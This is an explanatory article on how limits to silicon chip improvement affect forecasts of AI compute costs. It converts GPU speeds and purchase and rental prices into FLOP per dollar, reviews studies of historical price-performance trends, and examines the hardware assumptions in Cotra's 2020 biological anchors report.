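# Limits on silicon chip improvement and forecasts of the cost of AI computing

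## What do forecasters mean by the cost of compute, and why do limits on chips matter to it?

Computing power, or compute, is the amount of arithmetic that computers can perform. Developers train an AI model by running enormous numbers of multiplications and additions on specialised silicon chips, and models trained with more compute have mostly been more capable. Several forecasts of transformative AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did) therefore estimate how much compute it would take to train such a system, and then in what year someone could afford that much. To estimate the year, forecasters have to predict the price of compute ten to fifty years ahead, which depends on how much better silicon chips can still get.

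Chips have improved for about sixty years, largely because manufacturers kept shrinking their parts. Atoms have a fixed size and chips must shed the heat they produce, so the shrinking cannot continue indefinitely. Forecasters disagree about when it will stop and how much cheaper computation can still become by other means. They also use "the cost of compute" for several different quantities, and figures for the same chip can differ by more than a factor of ten depending on which one they mean.

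### Transistors, chips and FLOP

A transistor is a tiny electrical switch in which the voltage on one terminal controls whether current flows between two others. A few transistors wired together make a logic gate, which might output a 1 only when both inputs are 1, and a few thousand gates can multiply two numbers. A chip is a piece of silicon that carries transistors and the wires between them. Factories make many chips at once on thin circular slices of silicon, typically 300 mm across according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, and then cut the chips apart. The H100, an AI chip that Nvidia released in 2022 and many forecasters use as a reference point, has 80 billion transistors.

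The H100 is a GPU, or graphics processing unit. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, which requires doing the same calculations for many points at once. Training a neural network is similar because it mostly involves multiplying large grids of numbers, and a chip can work out each entry of the result independently. Teaching notes from the University of Illinois compare a GPU to a kitchen in which someone calls out one step at a time and every cook performs it together, each on their own ingredients. This arrangement works badly for jobs with many branching choices. A GPU also takes longer over any single instruction than an ordinary processor (a CPU), but it completes far more instructions in total.

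One floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these a chip performs each second. The speed depends on precision, the number of bits that represent each number. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 67 trillion FLOP/s for 32-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion for 16-bit numbers. The 16-bit figure assumes "sparsity", meaning that many of the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip, and it halves without that assumption, according to a hardware page from the University of Tübingen. The resulting speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is still some fifteen times the 32-bit speed, partly because the chip has dedicated circuits for multiplying grids of low-precision numbers. Comparing two charts of "GPU performance" therefore starts with checking which precision each one uses. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), for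 example, plots 32-bit speed, with a note that modern training usually runs faster because it uses lower precision.

### One conversion in full

Speed is a property of the chip alone. Price-performance divides speed by purchase price and comes in FLOP/s per dollar. FLOP per dollar goes one step further and counts all the operations that a dollar buys over the chip's working life. The sticker price on its own is a poor guide to any of this. Nvidia's flagship cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, yet by the count in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) the later chip performed seventeen times as much computation per dollar. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development.)

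For a chip with a speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16 bits, bought for $30,000 and run for four years, the sum goes like this:

- Price-performance: 10¹⁵ FLOP/s ÷ $30,000 ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar.
- Working life: four years ≈ 1.26 × 10⁸ seconds.
- Lifetime output at full speed: 10¹⁵ × 1.26 × 10⁸ = 1.26 × 10²³ FLOP.
- FLOP per dollar at peak: 1.26 × 10²³ ÷ 30,000 ≈ 4.2 × 10¹⁸.
- FLOP per dollar at one-third utilisation: about 1.4 × 10¹⁸.

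Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a real workload achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of essays on the role of hardware in forecasts of AI timelines, reports that Ajeya Cotra assumed a utilisation of one-third in her 2020 draft report on those timelines.

The other inputs are also debatable. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, and the lower price alone raises the peak figure to 4.8 × 10¹⁸. The four-year lifetime is close to the 3.9 years that typically passed, in Epoch AI's data, between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it, but chips keep working after that. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports an investor's analysis that assumes a useful life of six years, which would give 6.3 × 10¹⁸ at the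 $30,000 price. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, uses the same speed and price but counts only one year of operation, so its figure is about 10¹⁸ FLOP per year per dollar.

The worked figure also leaves out most costs beyond the chip itself. Epoch AI warns that chip prices omit the substantial cost of servers, clusters and data-centre buildings, and *GATE* adds cooling, networking, maintenance, software and staff. Electricity is a relatively small expense. An H100 that draws its full 700 watts for four years uses about 24,500 kilowatt-hours, which would cost roughly $2,000 at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, before cooling. If all these extras together doubled the total cost, FLOP per dollar would halve.

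### Renting instead of buying

Using a rental price avoids having to add up the costs of the building, power and staff, because the cloud company's hourly charge already covers them. The company also adds a profit margin and, when chips are scarce, charges as much as customers will pay. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts the price of an H100 on a one-year contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. The cloud provider Nebius set a price of $4.50 an hour from October 2026 for customers without a contract, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. An hour at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which gives the following comparison.

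| How the buyer gets the H100 | Price | FLOP per dollar at peak | At one-third utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase, four-year life | $30,000 | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| One-year rental, October 2025 | $1.70 an hour | 2.1 × 10¹⁸ | 7.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| One-year rental, March 2026 | $2.35 an hour | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 5.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| On-demand rental, October 2026 | $4.50 an hour | 8.0 × 10¹⁷ | 2.7 × 10¹⁷ |

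The top figure in the peak column and the bottom figure in the last column differ by a factor of about sixteen, although the silicon is identical throughout. Purchase and rental prices can also move in opposite directions. The estimated purchase price of an H100 fell gradually between 2023 and 2025, but CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) found in May 2026 that renting one cost more than it had several years earlier, because demand had exceeded supply. Purchase price is probably the better base for a forecast that looks decades ahead, since shortages are temporary, but rental price gives a more accurate estimate of what a training run costs this year.

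Some forecasters quote a rental-style unit without much explanation. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) gives "4e14 FLOPS per dollar per hour", which is the speed a buyer gets by paying rent of one dollar an hour. Multiplying by the 3,600 seconds in an hour gives 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, which is in line with the table, although the original figure looks thousands of times worse.

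### The identity behind the forecasts

With the units fixed, the core of a compute-based forecast is one multiplication:

**affordable training compute = spending on the training run × FLOP per dollar**

A billion dollars at 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar buys 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Forecasters then apply a multiplier for algorithmic progress, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with fewer operations. If better algorithms halve the requirement, the same run counts as 2.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP of "effective compute", measured against the older algorithms. Epoch AI's guide to Cotra's report uses the same three factors (spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic progress), and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later review of the report, expresses them as yearly multiples. If spending doubles each year and FLOP per dollar grows by a factor of 1.4, affordable compute grows by a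 factor of 2.8.

Keeping algorithms separate from chip design matters because, as *GATE* points out, a better algorithm improves the performance of every chip already in service, while a better chip design helps only those who buy the new chip.

Limits on chips matter because spending on training can't keep growing quickly. A company that starts with a small training budget can raise it a hundredfold in a few years, but no budget can outgrow the economy for long (Cotra capped spending at 1% of the largest country's GDP). Once spending grows only as fast as the economy, nearly all further growth in effective training compute has to come from cheaper computation and better algorithms.

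### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) traces it to a remark about cost that Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, made in 1965. Making a chip of a given size cost about the same however many transistors it carried, so doubling the number of transistors halved the cost of each. In Stanford's chart, the cost per transistor follows the predicted decline from 2004 until about 2012 and then levels off, though the data come from a 2019 industry talk and run only to about 2016. Generation names such as "3 nm" hide some of this slowdown, because they once gave the size of the smallest feature on the chip but are now marketing labels. Moore's law is also not about speed, and how much performance extra transistors add depends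 on the chip's design. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) credits the gains in price-performance partly to denser chips and partly to specialised design, so price-performance could still improve through design if transistors stopped shrinking.

Dennard scaling explains why smaller transistors used to run faster without making chips hotter. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the rule in 1974. If every dimension of a transistor and its voltage shrink by a factor of k, each switching event takes k³ times less energy. The transistor can also switch k times as often, so its power falls by a factor of k². Since k² times as many transistors fit in the same area, the heat per square millimetre stays constant. With k at about 1.4, a new generation brought twice the transistors, each running 40% faster, at the same temperature. This ended in the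 mid-2000s because transistors designed for very low voltages leak current even when they are off, so engineers could no longer lower the voltage in step with the size. *Transformative AI and Compute* shows CPU speeds keeping pace with transistor counts until 2005 and then falling behind. Designers turned to putting many processing units side by side on a chip, an approach that GPUs take much further. Heat has limited chip performance ever since, and a single AI chip now draws around 1,000 watts.

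### Three kinds of limit

People who say that chips are "hitting a limit" may mean that improvement is slowing, so that FLOP per dollar doubles every three years, say, instead of every two. They may mean that silicon will plateau within a few decades, after which only a different technology, such as computing with light, could bring large gains. Or they may mean a physical ceiling that applies to any technology. The usual example is the Landauer limit, the minimum energy that thermodynamics requires to erase one bit. This ceiling is expressed in joules, so converting it to FLOP per dollar requires assumptions about the prices of energy and equipment.

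A logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that Cotra used for each of her three factors, is enough to show when each kind of limit matters. Let H₀ be today's FLOP per dollar, K the highest value it can ever reach, and r the initial growth rate. Then

H(t) = K ÷ (1 + (K/H₀ − 1) · e^(−rt))

While H is far below the ceiling K, it is almost exactly H₀ · e^(rt), so K has almost no effect. When t is large, the exponential term approaches zero and H approaches K, whatever the growth rate r. The table gives the improvement over today for two doubling times and two ceilings, with values chosen only for illustration.

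| Initial doubling time | Ceiling (multiple of today) | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1,000 | 31 | 506 | 1,000 |
| 2 years | 1,000,000 | 32 | 1,023 | 971,000 |
| 3 years | 1,000 | 10 | 92 | 990 |
| 3 years | 1,000,000 | 10 | 102 | 94,000 |

After ten years, the doubling time makes a threefold difference and the ceiling makes almost none. After fifty years, fast and slow growth give the same result under the low ceiling, and a forecast that assumes the wrong ceiling is off by a factor of about a hundred if growth is slow or a thousand if it is fast. The ceiling starts to matter more than the doubling time roughly when unchecked growth would have reached it. For the low ceiling, that is after 20 years of fast growth or 30 of slow growth, and for the high one, after 40 or 60.

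This separation depends partly on the shape of the curve. A logistic curve hardly slows until H is within a factor of ten or so of the ceiling. In *GATE*, the growth rate is proportional to the remaining distance to the ceiling on a logarithmic scale, so hardware that has covered three of six orders of magnitude improves at half its original pace. If the initial doubling time is two years and research effort would otherwise keep growth steady, the *GATE* rule gives a 15-fold gain after ten years under the low ceiling and a 21-fold gain under the high one, compared with 31-fold and 32-fold for the logistic curve. Forecasters who believe that progress gets harder all the way up therefore have reason to consider the ceiling now.

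How much chip limits change a forecast date depends on how much computation the forecaster thinks is necessary. This example assumes a fixed budget of $10 billion, the 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar from the worked example, the logistic curve, and no improvement in algorithms. A training run of 10³⁰ FLOP needs computation about 70 times cheaper than today's. That takes 12 or 13 years with a two-year doubling time and about 19 with a three-year one, and the choice of ceiling shifts either figure by only a few months. A run of 10³⁴ FLOP needs a 700,000-fold improvement. Under the high ceiling, it becomes affordable after about 43 years with the two-year doubling time or 64 with the three-year one, but under the low ceiling it never fits the budget and would cost around $7 trillion.

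## How fast has computing for AI become cheaper so far?

Past prices give some evidence about the doubling time, which matters far more than the ceiling for roughly the first ten years of a forecast. Most studies find that AI chips have delivered between 25% and 50% more computation per dollar of purchase price each year. The figure depends on which chips a study counts, what numerical precision it assumes, and whose prices it uses. Rental prices, however, fell until late 2025 and then rose during 2026.

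### What buyers got for their money

Epoch AI's 2026 analysis starts from sales. It covers 24 accelerators (chips specialised for AI, including Nvidia's GPUs and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves) and estimates how many units of each were sold in every quarter from 2023 to 2025. For each quarter, it divides the combined peak performance of those chips by what buyers spent on them:

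**performance per dollar = Σ (performance of chip × units sold) ÷ Σ (price of chip × units sold)**

If half of the money spent in a quarter went to one chip, that chip therefore counts for half of that quarter's average. Performance is measured in bit-operations per second, which is the number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. In constant 2025 dollars, a dollar bought about 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in the first quarter of 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025. An exponential curve fitted to the twelve quarters grows by 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years.

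Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, when most spending went to the H100. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. The series contains only this one change of generation, and its uncertainty interval comes from resampling the twelve quarters, so the interval can't account for the possibility that the next generation brings a smaller gain. The estimated growth rate also depends on the curve fitted to the data. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives a 2.5-fold increase, or about 40% a year.

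A comparison over a longer period in the same analysis does support the higher rate. The GB300, the Blackwell chip that took over half of spending in the last quarter of 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did at its launch in 2016, after adjusting for inflation. It delivers roughly 200 times the performance, or about 37 times as much per dollar, which is again about 49% a year over nine years. However, this compares only two chips, and starting with the P100 makes the improvement look faster because it came out a year before Nvidia introduced tensor cores, its dedicated circuits for low-precision arithmetic.

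### What manufacturers released

Most other studies take a list of products with release dates and prices and fit a trend through them, so a chip that sold badly counts as much as one that sold in millions. In 2022, Epoch AI did this for 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that 32-bit speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. The doubling time was shorter for the GPUs that machine-learning researchers typically used (2.07 years) and longer for the fastest GPUs (2.95 years). An estimate from 2019 had been much slower, at 4.4 years. Epoch AI's 2023 follow-up, *Trends in machine learning hardware*, found similar doubling times of 2.1 years for machine-learning GPUs and 2.5 years for GPUs in general. It also estimated, from limited data, that 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores ran about ten times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a gain that a trend in 32-bit speed leaves out.

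*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025. Their 16-bit speed grew by 62.3% a year and their launch prices by 14.8%, so 16-bit speed per dollar grew by 40.8% a year. At 32 bits, speed per dollar grew by 31.3% a year. For the fastest GPU of each year, speed grew by 68.7% a year and price by 22.7%, so speed per dollar grew by about 38%, slightly less than for the whole range.

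The 16-bit result includes a gain that Nvidia can't repeat. Its chips had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so the study uses their 32-bit speeds for the earlier years. Adding 16-bit circuits and then tensor cores raised performance roughly tenfold, which contributes about 14% a year to the trend when spread over eighteen years.

*To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), a study of the cost of AI-generated content, refitted Epoch AI's hardware data and found that the price of a given 16-bit speed falls by 30% a year. At 0.7 times the price, a dollar buys 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43 times as much, so performance per dollar grows by 43% a year. That is much faster than the growth of around 30% a year that Epoch AI reported earlier in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024). When the study measures each chip at the lowest precision its tensor cores support, the price falls by 41% a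 year and performance per dollar grows by 69%.

The table converts the main results to the same terms. The last column shows how many times more computing a dollar would buy after ten years at that rate.

| Data | Precision | Price basis | Growth per year | Interval | Doubling time | Gain in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI 2026: 24 chips weighted by spending, 2023–2025 | Bit-operations | Chip, 2025 dollars | 49% | 36–66% | 1.7 years | 54× |
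| Epoch AI 2022: 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit | Chip | 33% | 29–36% | 2.5 years | 17× |
| Same study: 26 machine-learning GPUs | 32-bit | Chip | 40% | 25–57% | 2.1 years | 28× |
| Same study: 57 top GPUs | 32-bit | Chip | 26% | 22–31% | 3.0 years | 10× |
| Epoch AI 2023: machine-learning GPUs | 32-bit | Chip | 39% | – | 2.1 years | 27× |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues: 102 Nvidia GPUs, 2007–2025 | 16-bit | Chip at launch, no inflation adjustment | 41% | – | 2.0 years | 31× |
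| Same study | 32-bit | As above | 31% | – | 2.5 years | 15× |
| Same study: fastest GPU of each year | 16-bit | As above | 38% | – | 2.2 years | 24× |
| *To Store or To Regenerate?*: data-centre GPUs | 16-bit | Chip | 43% | – | 1.9 years | 35× |
| Same study | Lowest supported | Chip | 69% | – | 1.3 years | 196× |

The intervals in the 2022 rows are 95% intervals, converted from doubling times. Small differences in the growth column become large over a decade. Epoch AI's 2026 interval alone spans ten-year gains from 22-fold to 159-fold. The earlier example's 10³⁰ FLOP training run, which needed computation 70 times cheaper than today's, would become affordable after about 11 years at 49% growth a year, or about 16 years at 31%.

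### Why the figures differ

Much of the spread comes from differences in numerical precision. Halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed, so a plain count of operations rises every time a manufacturer adds a narrower number format. That is how the last row of the table reaches 69%. Counting bit-operations (operations multiplied by bit width) mostly cancels this effect, because doubling the speed while halving the width leaves the total unchanged.

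The newest chips are an exception. Del Sozzo and colleagues give Nvidia's B300, the GPU inside the GB300, a speed of 4,500 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 14,000 trillion at 4 bits. Multiplying each speed by the number of bits gives 36,000 trillion and 56,000 trillion bit-operations per second. The older B200 also reaches 36,000 trillion, at 16 bits. By this measure the B300 is ahead only on work that can use 4-bit numbers, which is probably why the GB300 offers about a third more performance per dollar than the GB200 in Epoch AI's data. A developer who trains at 8 or 16 bits would see an improvement of less than 49% a year.

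Google and Amazon use most of their chips themselves or rent them out, so these chips have no sale price. Epoch AI instead uses what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, whereas its price for an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's profit margin. By this measure, Google's TPU v6e offers 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100, compared with 2.3 times for Nvidia's GB300, although an outside buyer would probably have to pay more for the TPU. Including these chips seems to have little effect on the trend. The performance per dollar of Nvidia's chips alone improved by about 46% a year between the first quarter of 2023 (A100 and H100) and the last quarter of 2025 (H100, GB200 and GB300).

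Without adjusting for inflation, the 49% annual gain becomes 45%, which would reduce the ten-year gain from 54-fold to 41-fold. The choice of price index is partly a matter of judgement. Our World in Data chose US consumer prices after some debate, because they show what else the money could have bought, while Epoch AI uses a producer price index for the data industry in its comparison of leading chips. A forecaster who projects training budgets in constant dollars also needs a price trend in constant dollars, or the resulting estimate of computing power will be wrong.

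That comparison of leading chips also uses a broader price: the cost of a complete Nvidia server with eight GPUs, divided by eight. This includes the processors, networking and other hardware the GPUs need, so it can be much higher than the price of the chip alone. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a study of running AI models on discarded GPUs, cites a quote of $600,000 for an eight-GPU B200 system, or $75,000 per GPU, while *To Store or To Regenerate?* prices the B200 chip at $40,000. At these prices, counting the whole server nearly halves performance per dollar, but it changes the growth rate only if server prices change relative to chip prices.

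All of these series use peak arithmetic speed, but memory has improved much more slowly. In the data from Del Sozzo and colleagues, memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read its data) per dollar grew by only 7.8% a year, enough to double in about nine years. Work limited mainly by memory bandwidth has therefore become cheaper far more slowly than the table suggests.

But peak speed can also understate progress. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The agent figure accounts for memory and communication between chips. Both figures are totals rather than amounts per dollar, but they cover the same chips, so the money spent on those chips bought more improvement for agents than peak speeds indicate.

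### Did renters see the same fall?

The price of renting an H100 fell for about two years and then began to rise, according to the price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The composite index combines prices from across the cloud market, with more weight on the largest providers. The contract figures are the range that covers the middle half of the market.

| Period | Composite index, per hour | One-year contract, per hour |
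|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | – | $2.70–3.40 |
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $2.20–2.50 |
| First quarter of 2025 | $3.60 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | – | $2.10–2.70 |

The composite index fell by 57% between late 2023 and October 2025, and the midpoint of the contract range fell by 44% from its level in early 2023. By March 2026, contract prices had returned to their level of two years earlier. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rates they had signed two or three years before, and short-term capacity sold out. SemiAnalysis found that most of the industry had expected H100 rents to fall, because Blackwell chips compute more cheaply.

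From early 2023 to April 2026, the amount of H100 compute that a dollar could rent rose by about 27%, or 8% a year. Growth of 49% a year would have more than tripled it in three years. The 27% leaves out any gain from switching to a newer chip, but that gain is small for renters. At the prices Nebius set for October 2026, reported by Asianet Newsable, a B200 cost $8.50 an hour and an H100 $4.50. That is 1.9 times the rent for about 2.25 times the 16-bit speed, so a renter who switched got about 19% more 16-bit compute per dollar. Buyers gained far more from the new generation. Epoch AI estimates that the GB200 offers 76% more performance per dollar of purchase price than the H100.

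Rents kept rising after April. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reports in *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026) that, according to the GPU price tracker Silicon Data, the H100 went from just under $2 an hour in January 2026 to close to $3 by August, and the B200 from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80. Asianet Newsable reported in the autumn that a rival tracker, Ornn, had recorded rises since January of 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. The two companies disagree about how much the B200's rent rose, so the direction of these changes is more reliable than their size.

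Some older chips became cheaper to rent. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* groups advertised on-demand prices by the age of the chip. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median price rose from $2.12 to $5.45 an hour for chips released since 2024 and from $1.35 to $1.60 for those released from 2020 to 2023. For the oldest group, it fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The mix of chips and providers changes from month to month, which probably exaggerates the rise in the newest group.

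An hour on an H100 has no single price. *Spotlight* (2026), a paper on training with spare cloud capacity, found that Amazon, Google and Microsoft charged an average of $10.08 at standard rates in June 2026, and $2.87 for "spot" capacity, which they can take back at short notice. In September, *AquiLLM* (2026) found prices of $2 to $3.50 at specialist providers and $7 to $11 at the largest clouds. A month later, an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). SemiAnalysis points out that most rentals are under privately negotiated contracts of six months or more, and that advertised prices often change only after contract prices have moved. Forecasters should therefore use contract or transaction prices, and avoid comparing them with advertised prices from other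 years.

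## How much improvement did the 2020 biological anchors report expect from silicon chips?

The price records cover less than twenty years, so anyone who wants a price for 2050 or 2100 has to decide how far to extend them. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from AI, made that decision explicitly in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She expected silicon chips to deliver about 144 times as much computation per dollar after roughly 20 years. Her model has a much larger gain of about 2.5 million times between 2025 and 2100, but she could name specific sources for only a small part of that gain.

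In an interview for AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra defined transformative AI as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. She estimated the computation needed to train such a system with 2020 algorithms using six comparisons with biology, the "anchors" of the title. The lowest median in Epoch AI's guide to the report, 10²⁸ FLOP, comes from the computation one brain performs from birth to age 32. The highest, 10⁴¹ FLOP, comes from all the computation nervous systems have performed since neurons evolved. Cotra put 65% of the weight on three anchors for a neural network about as powerful as the brain, with central values of 10³², 3 × 10³⁴ and 10³⁷ FLOP.

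Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, quotes Cotra's guess that by 2040 a single project might spend $100 billion on the computation to train a transformative model. (The XPT was a 2022 forecasting tournament about existential risks.) Cotra's price curve implies about 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar for 2020, so $100 billion at 2020 prices buys about 10²⁸ FLOP, which is enough for only the lowest anchor. Reaching the others on that budget would require cheaper computation, better algorithms, or both.

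### Five factors that multiply to 144

Cotra's appendix on silicon chips in the medium term lists five factors, which *Transformative AI and Compute* summarises. One of them, a factor of 6 for chips designed for deep learning, is the product of two gains, so it takes up two rows here.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3 | 1.6 |
| Deep-learning chips: cheaper communication | 3 | 1.6 |
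| Deep-learning chips: 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers | 2 | 1 |
| Research costs spread over longer product cycles | 2 | 1 |
| Purchase price spread over longer use | 2 | 1 |
| Economies of scale, specialisation and optimisation | 2 | 1 |
| **Product** | **144** | **7.2** |

Over 20 years, 7.2 doublings means one every 2.8 years, or growth of 28% a year. That is near the bottom of the range that studies of past chip prices have found.

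Cotra expected only a factor of 3 improvement from the transistors themselves. If the cost per transistor kept halving every two years, it would take about three years to gain that much, and 20 years would bring a thousandfold gain.

Communication here means moving numbers between memory and the arithmetic circuits, or between chips. The passage that Hadshar quotes puts it at roughly 70–80% of the cost of a GPU. Chips with more localised memory could bring that cost closer to the cost of arithmetic, and Cotra estimated that this would cut the total by a factor of about 3. Her account of where chip design was heading came from Paul Christiano, one of the report's two technical advisers. (The other was Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic.)

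The factor of 3 looks a little high on these numbers. If communication accounts for 75% of the cost and arithmetic for 25%, cutting communication until it costs the same as arithmetic halves the total, for a gain of 2. A gain of 3 requires cutting the cost of communication by almost nine-tenths, and eliminating it would give a gain of only 4.

Chip design has moved in the direction Christiano described. Epoch AI found in its 2023 study of hardware trends that chip speed doubled every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth every 4.1 years, so arithmetic per unit of bandwidth doubled about every five years. This shift makes a FLOP cheaper, but a developer benefits only if the model can do more arithmetic with each number the chip fetches.

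Chips have already achieved the twofold gain from lower precision. According to *How to Think About GPUs*, the H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. Cotra had expected the whole sixfold gain from deep-learning chips to take 5 to 10 years.

All five factors are round numbers, and their errors compound when the factors are multiplied. If each were off by a factor of 1.5 in the same direction, the total could be as low as 19 (a doubling time of 4.7 years) or as high as 1,100 (a doubling time of 2.0 years). Independent errors would partly cancel, so a more typical range would be about 60 to 360.

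### Why slower progress makes chips cheaper

Better transistors and chip designs account for a factor of 18. The remaining factor of 8 comes from chips that cost less to make and own, and most of that saving depends on progress slowing down.

Research is the clearest case, because a chipmaker has to recover the cost of developing each generation before the next one replaces it. If generations last longer, the company can spread this cost over more chips, and competition should then push the price down. But this can halve the price only if research makes up more than half of it. Generations need to last three times as long if research accounts for 75% of the price (25% + 75% ÷ 3 = 50%), and six times as long if it accounts for 60%.

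Buyers also save, because their chips take longer to become obsolete. A four-year-old chip may not be worth its electricity and floor space when a new one offers four times as much computation per dollar. If new chips are only slightly better, the owner can keep the old one running. An H100 bought for $30,000 costs $7,500 a year over four years, but $3,750 a year over eight. This saving raises FLOP per dollar and eventually lowers rents, but it doesn't change price-performance.

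The last factor of 2 combines several effects of continuing to make the same chip. The manufacturer can produce more chips, waste less material and refine the design for its main use. *Transformative AI and Compute* describes the result as a fall in the cost of GPUs relative to the cost of the power they consume.

As chips get cheaper, electricity limits further savings. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, an H100 uses about $500 of electricity a year, so the chip and its power together cost about $8,000 a year. If only the chip's cost falls eightfold, the total falls to about $1,440, a 5.6-fold saving, and electricity's share rises from 6% to 35%. A full eightfold saving also requires cheaper power or chips that use less of it.

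These savings are also one-off, because lowering the price again in the same way requires doubling the length of the product cycle again. This is why Cotra expected silicon to reach a plateau. If progress doesn't slow, most of the eightfold saving disappears, but transistors or designs must have improved by more than she assumed. The 144-fold total therefore depends somewhat less on when progress slows than the separate factors do.

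### The price curve and its ceiling

The spreadsheet that produces Cotra's dates has no cell for the 144. It describes the price of compute with three separate inputs:

- FLOP per dollar in 2025: 4 × 10¹⁷
- Halving time of the price of compute: 2.5 years
- Maximum FLOP per dollar: 10²⁴

Cotra chose a halving time between those of two conflicting trends. From 2008 to 2018, prices halved about every 3.5 years, more slowly than before. Cotra thought this recent trend was probably more informative and fairly likely to reflect diminishing returns in chip manufacturing. But the faster trend had lasted much longer and had continued through more than one change of hardware, so she didn't want to extend the slow decade over a period several times its length. A technical adviser also told her that Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, was more consistent with a halving time of 2 to 2.5 years.

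With these inputs, the logistic formula gives the following path.

| Year | FLOP per dollar | Multiple of the 2025 value |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.0 × 10¹⁷ | 1 |
| 2040 | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 64 |
| 2050 | 4.1 × 10²⁰ | 1,000 |
| 2075 | 3.0 × 10²³ | 740,000 |
| 2100 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 million |

The ceiling is 6.4 orders of magnitude above the 2025 value. *Transformative AI and Compute* rounds this to six and notes that computing gained twice as many orders of magnitude between the 1960s and the 2020s. So the ceiling seems to be a judgement about how progress over the next 80 years will compare with the last 60, rather than a calculation from the physics of any particular device.

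The forecast curve ends far above the silicon plateau. Going back two cost halvings from 2025 gives 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2020, and multiplying by 144 puts the plateau at 1.4 × 10¹⁹. The curve passes that level in about 2038, then rises by another factor of about 70,000.

Cotra thought this extra gain could come from improvements to silicon that nobody had yet foreseen, or from a move to what she called "an exotic form of hardware". She singled out optical computing because companies were already working on it. Three-dimensional circuits, quantum computing and reversible computing (which saves energy by not erasing bits) seemed more distant to her. She said she would bet that effective FLOP per dollar would eventually pass the plateau, possibly by several orders of magnitude, but she did not estimate how much each technology would add.

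The ceiling in the report's spreadsheet makes little sense unless something like optical chips replaces silicon, though the spreadsheet has no date for that replacement. Epoch AI's guide lists new paradigms such as optical computing among the possibilities that the report leaves out, which is wrong, or at least misleading, in the case of hardware.

At the plateau, $100 billion buys 1.4 × 10³⁰ FLOP, enough to meet the median requirement of only one anchor, to which Cotra gives 5% weight. At the ceiling, it buys 10³⁵ FLOP, enough for four anchors with a combined weight of 60%. Better algorithms would reduce the requirements in both cases.

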